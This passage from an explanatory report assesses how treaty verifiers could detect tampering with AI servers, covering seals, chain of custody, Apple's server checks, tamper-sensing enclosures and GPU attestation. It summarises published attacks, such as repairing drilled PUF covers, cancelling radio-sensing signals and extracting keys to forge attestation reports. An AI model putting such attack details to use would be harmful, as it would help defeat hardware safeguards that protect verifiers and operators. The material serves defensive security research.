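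His team responded by reversing what a seal stores. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an intrusion until someone checks it, which gives the intruder time to erase the evidence or fit a new seal. An "anti-evidence" seal starts with secret information and destroys it when the container is opened. One prototype, the Time Trap, cost less than $8 in parts. It uses a secret key to calculate a different code for each minute. When someone opens the container, it displays that minute's code and erases the key. An intruder can read that code but cannot work out the one that should appear when the owner opens the container later. A random two-byte code would leave a guesser one chance in 65,536. The inspector also has to report the code to headquarters, which makes it hard to fake an inspection.

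The studies' effect outside Los Alamos is harder to trace. When the IAEA invited proposals for a better metal seal, it asked for a design that would show tampering more obviously, which fits Johnston's criticism. But it also wanted seals that inspectors could authenticate in the field, which could have justified a new design even without his results.

### Does a large data centre make cheating harder?

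Petrie and Aarne give no test or estimate to support their view that it would be hard to defeat seals across much of a data centre without being noticed. Johnston's figures suggest that the labour, at least, would not prevent it. At his average of 1.4 minutes per seal, defeating 25,000 seals would take one person about 580 hours, or 15 working weeks. At his average cost of 62 cents for a repeat attack, the materials would cost about $15,500. Opening and altering the trays would take far longer, but a government that controls the building may have months.

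Their argument is stronger if it rests on the chance that the prover makes a mistake. Suppose the prover defeats 500 seals, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of showing a flaw that the verifier notices. The prover then has a 99 percent chance of escaping notice on any one seal, but only about a 0.7 percent chance (0.99^500) of escaping notice on all 500.

The most important assumption is that the checks on different seals are independent. If a technique leaves no trace that the inspectors know how to find, it will work on the five-hundredth seal as well as on the first, and the prover can practise until it has such a technique. A verifier can make this riskier by using several kinds of seal and by keeping the ones it removes, so that a laboratory that later learns of a new technique can check old seals for it. Petrie and Aarne also suggest several layers of protection and round-the-clock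 cameras, which most data centres already have. A camera helps because a technique that defeats the seals does not also defeat the camera. Scale therefore favours the verifier when its checks fail for different reasons, but a large number of identical seals gives much less protection than the same number of independent checks.

### The custody of one server

A seal covers one joint for one period. To conclude that nobody has tampered with a server since it left the factory, the verifier has to link the records for many such periods into a chain of custody.

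A compute tray's chain of custody begins when the finished server passes its factory test. Someone the verifier trusts then photographs the boards, records the serial numbers of the replaceable parts and the firmware versions, and closes and seals the case. The verifier needs its own copy of this baseline record, because a prover with the only copy can alter both the tray and the photographs.

The tray then travels in a crate with a separate seal. The crate seal can show that somebody opened the shipment even if the tray seal looks untouched, and the shipping documents should name everyone who had custody. Johnston sees an advantage in placing a seal inside the container, because an attacker then can't pass off damage to it as a shipping accident. On arrival, staff should examine the seals before they cut anything, then compare the tray with its baseline record. If they unpack the tray first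 and check the paperwork the next day, they can't tell whether a missing seal came off in transit or in the warehouse.

Once the tray is in its rack, cameras and door records provide much of the evidence that it was left alone. The cameras need protection too, and the IAEA seals its own surveillance equipment. A tamper-evident camera has a housing that shows if it has been opened, and it can digitally sign and number each picture so that a missing or substituted one is easy to notice. Reviewing the pictures is tedious, but the IAEA has approved image-recognition software for the job at seven Canadian facilities. The agency also uses laser curtains, which detect when someone enters a protected area, as an alternative to sealing each nuclear storage cask separately. Laser curtains might also suit a row of racks that people rarely need to approach.

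Camera footage is mainly useful for revealing an opening that nobody reported. If it shows a person removing a tray at 3 a.m., there should be a matching door entry and repair order. It does not show what a technician's hands are doing inside the tray. MIRI also proposes unannounced inspections and guards from several countries, working in mixed teams that watch one another. These measures would make it harder to bribe one guard or prepare the room for a visit.

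Repairs are the most awkward part because an honest technician has to break the seal. Someone must record the reason for the repair, the part removed and the part installed, then photograph the interior and apply a new seal before the tray returns to service. The replacement part also needs a baseline record and unbroken custody since the factory. Otherwise, a storeroom of spares becomes the easiest way to get an implant into a well-guarded machine. If one tray in 20 needed opening each year, a site with 25,000 trays would open more than three a day.

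Nuclear inspectors face a similar burden in Sweden, where a planned repository for spent fuel will receive sealed casks almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers it too much work for IAEA inspectors to attend every time, and looks at letting the operators apply and remove the seals. Under the same arrangement in a data centre, the prover's technicians would reseal the prover's servers. The verifier would then need cameras on the repair bench, or seals whose codes the technicians could not predict, and would still want to open some of the repaired trays itself.

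### What a gap does

Nuclear safeguards inspectors use an unbroken chain of custody to maintain what they call continuity of knowledge. They measure some nuclear material once, seal it, and rely on that measurement for as long as the seal and cameras show that nobody has touched the material. If the chain breaks, the measurement is no longer evidence of what is there now.

The IAEA's recent experience in Iran shows what can happen when inspectors lose continuity of knowledge. Before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, almost all of which it had verified. It then withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) stated that the agency could give no information on the current size, composition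 or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The agency had lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the affected facilities. Inspectors can no longer rule out that Iran diverted some of it, although the loss does not show that it did.

A much shorter gap can have the same effect on a server. Suppose a tray leaves the factory with a good seal, spends one night in a warehouse with a broken camera, and arrives with a different seal that the shipping company says it fitted after a customs inspection. The explanation may be true, but every later seal, picture and door record shows only that the tray has not changed since it arrived. These records would not reveal an implant added in the warehouse.

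The IAEA uses two independent measures on some material, such as a seal and a camera, so that the record stays unbroken if one fails. It reported in 2025 that its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would leave 25 unexplained gaps among 25,000 trays, so a second measure would be worth using on the trays too.

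After a gap in custody, the verifier has to inspect the item again and start a new chain of custody. This is easier for uranium, because instruments can measure its quantity and enrichment directly, whereas a server has thousands of parts in which something might be hidden. If the verifier still has detailed photographs from before the gap, it can compare the tray with them, and the comparison will be as reliable as the photographs. If it has only a serial number and a broken seal, it has to compare the tray with other units or take it apart.

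### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a process like this for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that nobody except the user, not even its own staff, can see the personal data in a request. Someone who altered a server could expose that data, so Apple begins checking the hardware at the factory.

Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*, a critical article from a company that works on privacy technology, quotes Apple's description of how it checks and seals its servers. Apple inventories the server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, Apple carries out "extensive revalidation" before allowing it into service. Several Apple teams take part, and Apple says an observer from outside the company also monitors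 the process.

Apple's final checks are meant to confirm that each server arrived in exactly the state in which it left the factory, according to an auditor's report that Apple (2026) published in June. People from three separate Apple teams must be present at a formal session, where a software toolkit runs five checks on each server. Only a server that passes all five receives a digital certificate, which comes from a signing system that Apple keeps offline. The toolkit also looks for certificates issued outside these sessions. Apple requires a chain of custody for the hardware throughout its life, including after delivery.

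The certificate is the most useful part of this design for anyone planning a similar system, because a server that fails its checks doesn't get one and can't join the service without it. In many warehouses, by contrast, a person who finds a damaged seal can ignore it and plug the machine in.

Outsiders can examine much of the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers a security guide, a way to inspect the data-centre software, and rewards for finding flaws. Users' devices send requests only to servers whose software matches an entry in a public log. None of this lets a researcher see the factory images, examine a seal, or learn how many servers failed revalidation.

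The auditors concluded that Apple's controls were effective enough to provide reasonable assurance between May 2025 and April 2026. That is better evidence than Apple's word alone, but the report is for Apple, certain security researchers and business customers, and under its terms, other readers should not rely on it. Some of the servers are in buildings that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, where the auditors did not test physical security. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports each year and expects them to keep video of the entrances to server areas for 90 days, so the video may be gone if an intrusion is discovered four months later.

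Apple's process is a sensible defence against someone who interferes with a server on its way to the data centre. It gives customers no independent check on Apple, because Apple takes the first images, applies the seals and decides whether the server still matches those images. A treaty verifier could use most of the same steps, but it would need its own copy of the images and its own staff present.

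## Can an enclosure detect that it has been opened?

The tamper switch that Apple activates before it ships a server is the simplest kind of sensing enclosure, and commercial security modules used the same idea decades ago. The textbook chapter *Physical Tamper Resistance* describes early modules, such as the IBM 3848, as small computers in strong metal cases. They kept their keys in memory that loses its contents without power, and opening the case cut the power. But a switch reacts only when the lid moves, so it misses someone who drills through the side of the case and inserts a probe. To detect drilling, an enclosure must sense intrusion across its whole wall or throughout the space inside.

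### Conductive meshes

A mesh is a thin conductor that winds back and forth across the enclosure wall. A circuit inside the enclosure constantly measures the mesh's resistance, which jumps when a drill cuts the conductor and drops when a tool bridges two tracks. Other designs measure capacitance, the amount of charge that neighbouring conductors hold at a given voltage. Capacitance changes when a foreign object comes close, even if no conductor breaks.

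*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) calculates the smallest hole that a mesh is certain to detect. If a second layer of tracks fills the gaps in the first, any hole at least twice as wide as a track must cut completely through one. If the mesh has gaps as wide as its tracks, the hole must be at least three times as wide as a track. A standard for payment terminals specifies tracks about 0.15 millimetres wide, so a mesh without gaps built to that standard would be certain to detect holes about 0.3 millimetres wide or larger.

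The best-known products with such a mesh are hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys and compute with them. IBM's 4765, a plug-in card, has a four-layer mesh, with tracks at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the most sensitive layer. The layout differs between cards, so an attacker cannot find a safe route by dissecting a spare card. Hard, opaque resin surrounds the mesh, and other sensors detect light inside.

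The weakness of this design is its battery. The sensing circuit has to run from the day the factory arms it until the end of the card's service, including during shipping. Heat, cold and vibration can cause false alarms, so these modules typically travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. If the battery runs flat, the card loses its keys and nobody can tell whether it is intact. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, add that a battery supplies too little power for a very sensitive measurement.

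### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its keys. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes two certified products that do this differently. Amazon's level 3 module has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal switch. IBM's level 4 module, the 4767, has a mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors.

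A higher level does not always mean a finer mesh. HP's Atalla module had tracks one millimetre wide, in a single loop, and was certified at both levels 3 and 4. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find between the two versions was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with a level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported breaks in these devices, though someone had broken an older IBM module. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the lack of known breaks means the devices are secure.

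The certificate applies to a design, so it cannot show that a particular card was clean when the factory armed its sensors. It also covers whether the module protects its keys, not whether an inspector could find traces of an attack a year later. In some related certification schemes, evaluators score the effort needed to get through the enclosure and extract something useful, and the product passes if the score is high enough. A hole in the enclosure does not count as an attack by itself. As Immler and colleagues point out, some attack is therefore always possible, and the certificate only shows that it would be laborious. No level of FIPS 140 measures what a state laboratory could do with a hundred spare units and a year to practise.

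### A wall that produces a key

To avoid the battery, Immler and colleagues built a cover that acts as a physically unclonable function and produces the device's key. The cover is a flexible circuit board, 14 centimetres square, with two layers of electrodes. At each of 128 points, a circuit compares two capacitances that would be equal if manufacturing were perfect. The real differences are typically below 20 femtofarads, less than a two-thousandth of the total capacitance.

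When the device starts, the circuit first checks for broken or shorted electrodes. It then measures the 128 differences, sorts each into one of 40 bands, and combines the results into a key that decrypts the device's sensitive data. The device stores no key while the power is off.

The researchers made 115 covers and drilled into several of them. A 0.3-millimetre hole changed at least 23 of the 128 points. They estimated that each point contributes at least 3.46 bits of unpredictability, so an attacker who knew the values of all the unchanged points would still have to guess about 80 bits, which they considered infeasible.

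Repairs made the attacks much more dangerous. The team drilled a 5-millimetre hole, reconnected the cut electrodes with very thin copper wire, and found only 18 points still wrong, which left about 62 bits to search. Reconnecting some electrodes from the inside before mounting the cover had made this attack easier. After the team repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole, eight points were wrong, which left roughly 28 bits, or about 200 million possibilities, few enough for a computer to search. A separate measurement of total capacitance also revealed both repairs. Unlike a missing key, which nobody can bypass, that measurement only helps if the attacker cannot disable the circuit that acts on it.

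Temperature causes a related problem because the readings drift as the cover warms up. The system has to correct these small errors, but in doing so it can also correct some of the errors caused by drilling. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma and looks for codes that would correct errors from temperature but not from drilling. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 and +60 °C and still got usable readings, but they had not yet filled the assembly with resin, as a finished product would require. They also did not have the laser needed to try what they call a "Frankenstein" attack, in which someone patches a hole with a piece of another cover.

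Petrie and Aarne raise two further objections. First, producing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running machine, so the cover would also need continuous sensing. Second, losing the key disables an accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware, and a single leaked copy of that firmware could make every damaged unit usable again. The second objection matters less to a verifier who only wants evidence, because a device without its key still cannot sign an attestation.

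### Radio waves inside the case

A cover of this kind suits a circuit board better than a whole server. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly a signal from one reached the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce off every surface, so the result is a fingerprint of the interior. If the original strength at one frequency is *a* and the new strength is *b*, the difference is:

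d = 1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

The value *d* is 0 when the strengths are equal, 0.2 when one is double the other, and close to 1 when they are very different. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. In a harder test, a robot repeatedly lowered a 1-millimetre-thick needle 40 millimetres into a working Dell server through holes in the lid. The test ran for ten days while the processors alternated between idling and full load. The team had already discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that varied most in normal use. The system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than $5 each.

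These results are impressive for such a small object, but the tests covered limited conditions. The 117 positions were in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, and about 50 other reachable positions were outside it. The researchers also chose a threshold that produced no false alarms in their own data, which does not show how often another server would raise one. They tested only metal needles, inserted through holes they had drilled beforehand. A plastic probe carrying a very fine wire might disturb the waves much less. The underside of the motherboard is probably a weak spot, because the system is least sensitive near the walls.

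Fans can also interfere with detection. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a much narrower band of frequencies in a desktop computer, with a thinner needle. When they set the threshold with the fan off and then switched the fan on, 83 percent of normal measurements caused a false alarm. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of needle insertions. After the team added a panel of 64 small reflectors and adjusted them to minimize the fan's effect, the system missed 23 percent of insertions, with no false alarms.

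The panel also helps against an attacker who has built a replica. The attacker could use the replica to measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit an opposite signal to cancel the change. If the panel switches between secret settings, the attacker does not know which signal to send. In simulated attacks with a wider band, fewer than one insertion in ten escaped detection. This is useful for treaty verification, where the prover may own thousands of identical servers to practise on.

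### Heat, repairs and power

An AI server is much harder to enclose than a plug-in card because it produces far more heat. NVIDIA's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts, so four of them in one tray produce up to 4.8 kilowatts. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for its 4765 card.

Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the barrier. It could go between the chip and its cooling plate, but then it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Or it could surround both, in which case the heat has to cross it some other way. Air could pass through a block of metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid could pass through a similar filter. Or the coolant could stay in a closed loop inside and transfer its heat to a second loop through a heat exchanger in the barrier, so that no liquid would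 cross it. These designs still need to be built and tested against attacks. Power and network cables also have to pass through the barrier.

Larger enclosures need repairs more often. Suppose each accelerator has an independent 2 percent chance per year of a fault that needs hands-on work. The table leaves out faults in other parts, so the real figures would be higher.

| What the enclosure surrounds | Chance of a repair inside it each year | Main advantage | Main drawback |
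|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 2% | An attacker may need specialised laboratory tools | The rest of the server stays exposed |
| A tray with four accelerators | 8% | It can also protect the board and management controller | One failed part means opening the whole tray |
| A rack with 72 accelerators | 77% | It needs the least adaptation to a particular chip | One breach gives access to all 72 |

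An operator could seal in a few spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where a dead chip disrupts the routes around it. For existing servers, enclosing each tray looks like the best compromise. The enclosure would cover the circuit boards where an implant would probably go, and technicians could carry the whole tray to a supervised bench.

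After an authorised repair, the enclosure needs a new reference measurement. A radio system can simply record the interior again. The resin-filled cover that Immler and colleagues designed does not allow even its owner to service what is inside. If a prover could reset the reference without the verifier, it could open the tray, add an implant and record the altered interior as normal, so the verifier would have to control the reset.

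Power cuts affect the three methods differently. Battery-backed meshes keep sensing until the battery fails. Staat and colleagues say that a radio system must treat any loss of its own power as a possible intrusion, so it needs a battery too. A key-producing cover can stay unpowered for months and still reveal unrepaired damage at the next start. This makes it the most attractive of the three for shipping and storage.

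False alarms limit how drastic an enclosure's response to suspected tampering can be. If each of 25,000 trays raised one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to investigate about 68 a day. Destroying the accelerators each time would be ruinous, while only recording the event would require just an inspection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an all-clear message, and that someone should investigate when the messages stop.

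### Sensors on the back of the chip

In November 2026 the chip designer AMD announced a commercial product that puts the boundary inside the chip package. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, the Versal TR family has a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, bonded to the entire back of the main one. Most high-performance chips sit face down, with bare silicon on top. Because silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, an attacker who removes the lid can watch the transistors switch or disturb them with a laser. In a Versal TR chip, the sensor layer blocks the view, and the chip does not start if someone has removed or tampered with the layer.

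AMD says the two pieces have a "cryptographic binding" but has not explained the term. It may mean that an attacker cannot substitute another sensor layer. AMD also warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified attacks. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, so no outside laboratory can test the claim before then.

These are adaptable chips for defence, finance, industry and data-centre networking, and they are much smaller than an AI accelerator. A large accelerator also loses most of its heat through its back, so a sensor layer there would have to conduct perhaps a kilowatt. The layer would also miss an implant elsewhere on the board, like the ones beside genuine security chips in the tampered wallets. AMD has not extended the protection to its server processors. In September 2026 it said that their memory protection was not designed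 to resist a new physical attack on servers, and that it would not release a fix.

### Enclosures for AI accelerators

Most work on enclosing accelerators comes from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In this design, a small processor monitors what an accelerator does. Outsiders can audit the processor, and a secure enclosure stops the owner from interfering with the processor or the accelerator. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) already listed the enclosure among the main components.

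Petrie and Aarne's plan made a tamper-evident enclosure the first of four projects. They estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce something deployable within one to three years. The project would include attacks by an outside team and rules for maintenance. They wanted complete systems by 2027, in time for the large data centres companies were planning. They thought an extra cost of 1 or 2 percent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances.

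There is little public evidence of progress. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes, but a job advertisement is weak evidence for such a strong claim. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof accelerator enclosures among the proposed solutions for verification, citing work by Happel from the same year. In 2025, Baker and colleagues treated the design and manufacture of such enclosures as an open problem, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* described protection against attackers with a state's resources as an open problem too. No one has published a test of the key-producing cover or the radio system on a modern, liquid-cooled AI server.

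### Can anyone leave the hardware unguarded?

Petrie and Aarne are fairly optimistic about enclosures. They judge from the public literature that the best ones are very difficult to get past, and they expect several layers to be stronger than one. But they concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They cannot estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional device, which matters a great deal when a data centre has tens of thousands.

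Cankaya starts from the same weakness but is more cautious. In his July 2026 working paper, he writes that full assurance against a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, "if ever", when the verifier does not know everything the adversary can do. He treats seals and physically unclonable functions as helpful extra layers, but his system relies on cameras, sensors or guards of diverse backgrounds to watch the hardware for as long as it is in use.

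They disagree partly because Cankaya is discussing full assurance, while Petrie and Aarne want to make sure that nobody can secretly alter a large number of devices. An enclosure might achieve the second goal without the first if every attack took a skilled team two weeks and sometimes left marks. Petrie and Aarne also suggest cameras, so they would not leave the machines entirely unwatched. The main disagreement is about how much guarding a good enclosure could replace.

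A serious trial would partly settle whether an enclosure can detect that it has been opened. The attackers should have the full design, plenty of replicas and months to prepare, because a treaty prover would have all of these. The results should include the time and cost of each successful entry, the number of units ruined, and any traces that a laboratory could find afterwards. The trial would also have to be large. If the enclosure detected all of 30 independent attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, and lowering that upper bound to 1 percent would take about 300 attempts, all detected. Measuring false alarms would require a separate test of about a year, with the enclosures on working accelerators at full load and undergoing ordinary repairs.

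A cheap attack that worked repeatedly and left no trace would prove Cankaya right about that design. If several strong teams failed to find such an attack, that would support Petrie and Aarne, though less conclusively, since a state might know a technique the teams had not thought of. Petrie and Aarne say that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge the strongest enclosures. Those governments have good reason to keep any successful attack secret, so the lack of a publicly known attack is weak evidence that an enclosure is safe from them.

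Until someone runs such trials, Cankaya's assumption is the safer one for a treaty. Guarding does not require new hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that purpose-built facilities able to protect AI models from the most capable states can be built today with proven technology. But such a facility protects the owner's models from outsiders, so a treaty verifier would still need its own people or cameras inside.

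## What can a server's own electronics reveal about tampering?

A server's chips can supply evidence about tampering, which a verifier can collect over a network in seconds without breaking a seal. Attestation is the most mature way to get this evidence, and NVIDIA already offers it on its data-centre GPUs. Researchers have also tried to recognise altered circuit boards and substituted chips from small differences in their electrical behaviour, but so far only in small experiments.

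### How an accelerator answers a challenge

A verifier may want to check that a GPU in a compute tray is genuine and runs NVIDIA's own firmware. This check starts at the factory, where NVIDIA gives each GPU a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The private key stays inside the root of trust, the small part of the chip that starts the chain of checks on everything else. Only the chip should be able to sign with that key, and anyone with the certificate can check the signature.

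When the GPU starts, the root of trust calculates a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single bit gives a completely different number. The first piece of firmware then hashes the second, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements. Attestation reports them to somebody else, whereas secure boot makes the chip refuse any firmware that lacks the maker's signature. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite. Attestation needs a private key that stays secret, because anyone who extracts it can forge reports.

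A standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) ties the keys to the measurements. It comes from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry body. The chip begins with a secret, S₀, that only its hardware can read, and derives a new secret for each stage of firmware:

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(F₁))

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(F₂))

F₁ and F₂ are the pieces of firmware, H is the hash, and HMAC is a function that mixes a secret with other data and is infeasible to reverse. Each secret becomes unreadable before the next piece of firmware runs. If someone alters F₁, then S₁ and S₂ both change, as do the keys the chip derives from them. The altered firmware cannot recover the old keys, so its signatures no longer match the old certificates.

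NVIDIA uses this scheme in its BlueField-3 data processing unit. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of certificates. One certificate contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs during normal operation. The key for the last certificate signs the measurements.

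The verifier requests those measurements using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard set of messages between components. The verifier asks for the device's certificates, sends a fresh random number, and asks for a signed reply that covers both the number and the measurements. An attacker could not reuse a recorded reply, because it would cover the wrong number. NVIDIA supports SPDM on BlueField-3, several generations of its network cards, and the switch chip that links its newest GPUs.

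The verifier still needs to know what the measurements should be. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its official firmware and runs a service that compares a GPU's reply with them. In the arrangement Intel documents, NVIDIA's service checks the GPU, while a separate Intel service checks the part of the server that runs on an Intel processor. NVIDIA's result also covers the certificates, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes fields for whether a certificate is no longer valid and why. The result also shows whether the owner has put the GPU into a debugging mode that weakens its protections.

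Outsiders usually can't inspect the root of trust on which all this depends. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs, addresses this with Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. Caliptra uses DICE to derive its keys. Anyone can check the design for mistakes, but this doesn't show whether a particular chip matches it. Much of NVIDIA's system remains closed. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) tries to explain that system, and the scarcity of public specifications made the research harder.

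### Who can use it

Attestation on NVIDIA's GPUs is part of confidential computing, which encrypts and isolates data while a chip processes it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Attestation may be awkward for a buyer with one or two cards. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the owner of two second-hand H100 cards worries that they report the ID number of a different H100 version. Each card also has a sticker over a screw, which the owner does not believe the factory put there. The reply recommends attestation, but the owner would first need an Intel or AMD processor with its own confidential mode and the software to run a protected virtual machine.

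Large operators can more easily use Fleet Intelligence, a service NVIDIA released in May 2026 that monitors all of a customer's data-centre GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). A small program on each server reports temperatures, errors and power use, checks that drivers and firmware are consistent across the fleet, and uses attestation to verify firmware integrity. A treaty verifier should trust the attestation more than the other data, because the prover controls the server that runs the program and could falsify a temperature reading, but could not forge the GPU's signature without the key.

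### Checking the parts list on arrival

A GPU's attestation covers only that GPU. For the rest of the machine, the TCG has defined the platform certificate, a signed list of the components in a computer when it left the factory. SP 1800-34, the 2022 NIST guide that defined device integrity, demonstrates how a buyer can use such a certificate.

At the factory, the manufacturer records the maker, model and, where available, serial number of each component, such as the memory modules, drives and network cards. It signs the list and links it to the computer's trusted platform module (TPM), a security component with its own key. Without that link, an attacker could present a genuine list from another machine. When the computer arrives, a technician starts it and runs software that checks the manufacturer's signature, checks that the TPM holds the right key, lists the components again and compares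 the two lists. If a memory module has a different serial number, the technician sets the machine aside until someone can explain the difference. NIST also has organisations repeat the comparison while the computer is in service. One of the tools in the demonstration came from the NSA.

Authorised repairs would soon make the original list useless, so the TCG also allows a supplementary certificate that records what has changed. In a data centre covered by a treaty, the verifier would want to sign these supplements as well, so that the prover could not swap a part and certify the change itself.

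Some manufacturers lock a computer during shipping. The machine will not start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know, as Ruiloba Portilla describes. This makes it harder for an interceptor to start the machine and change its settings, but it does not stop anyone from soldering a part to the board.

The inventory's weakness is that it depends on what the components report about themselves. A memory module, for example, stores its model and serial number in a small chip, and an attacker who can rewrite that chip can copy the old module's serial number onto its replacement. A component with its own private key, such as one of NVIDIA's newer network cards, is much harder to impersonate. Capacitors, connectors and most cables cannot report anything.

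### An implant beside a genuine chip

According to NVIDIA, attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. Like the authenticity test that the tampered Ledger wallets passed, it does not rule out an implant nearby. The table shows what two of these checks would reveal after four changes to a compute tray.

| Change | GPU attestation | Comparison with the platform certificate |
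|---|---|---|
| Someone modifies the GPU's firmware | A wrong measurement | Nothing |
| Someone substitutes another genuine GPU | Nothing, unless the verifier expects a particular key | A new serial number |
| Someone fits a drive that reports the old drive's serial number | Nothing | Nothing, unless the drive has its own key |
| Someone attaches an implant that silently taps a wire | Nothing | Nothing |

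The implant in the last row goes undetected because the inventory software queries only components that are supposed to respond, and an implant that only monitors signals doesn't need to respond.

Attesting more components helps detect changed firmware, but not a device that only listens to traffic. In one mode for servers with several GPUs, NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches connecting the GPUs but removed encryption from the links to improve performance. Someone who tapped a link might therefore read the traffic even though every GPU and switch passed its check.

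Attestation coverage is also uneven. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes today's attestation as a patchwork across processors, accelerators and network chips. Aarne wants to extend it to a whole data centre and combine it with tamper-evident cameras and door controls that outsiders can check. Standards would have to come first, because governments can't require or negotiate over something that nobody has defined precisely.

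NIST's first document on AI data centres does not fill this gap. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST published in July as SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and networking gear to install backdoors. They count firmware threats among the most significant, single out the baseboard management controller, and recommend hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. But they leave supply chain security to a separate project and give no procedure for checking the components of a delivered server. They also describe a root of trust as effective against hardware and firmware attacks, which is too broad a claim because their only example is an attack on start-up firmware. The lack of a checking procedure matters more in AI data centres than in most others because, as Guo and Tomlinson note, hardware there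 fails daily and sometimes hourly, and technicians presumably fit new parts after many of those failures.

Someone with physical access to a server's memory may also be able to undermine the attestation that the server produces, as researchers did in 2025. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their protections. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing similarly indicates that the technology is not designed to withstand advanced physical attacks.

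That limit is reasonable for a company that rents servers from a reputable cloud provider and mainly fears hackers, but it is poorly suited to a treaty because the prover has the machines to itself for months. A prover that extracted a GPU's key could use it to sign false reports on another machine, and the verifier would see valid signatures. Attestation is therefore much more useful for showing what firmware is running when an enclosure or guards prevent access to the chips.

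### Electrical fingerprints of a board

An implant that sends nothing over any data connection may still change the board's electrical properties. Chips draw current through a network of copper layers, capacitors and voltage regulators. This network's impedance, which is its opposition to alternating current, varies with frequency. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) explains that each component affects the impedance at particular frequencies. Adding a part, removing a capacitor or replacing a chip should therefore change the impedance at some frequencies.

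One way to measure the curve is to send a weak signal into the power wiring and record how much of it comes back. If the network's impedance is Z and the instrument's is Z₀, usually 50 ohms, the reflected fraction is:

Γ = (Z − Z₀) / (Z + Z₀)

A power network has a very low impedance, so it reflects nearly all of the signal. The reflection coefficient Γ is −0.9996 at 10 milliohms and −0.9992 at 20 milliohms. Doubling the impedance changes the reading by only 0.0004, so this method needs a precise instrument and good electrical contact.

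Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and his colleagues have published much of the research on this idea. In *ImpedanceVerif* (2022), Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik avoided external instruments by building the measuring circuit inside a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. They altered commercial development boards and chip packages as an attacker might when preparing to extract secrets. The measurements changed even when they only polished the package slightly or held an electromagnetic probe near it without touching it.

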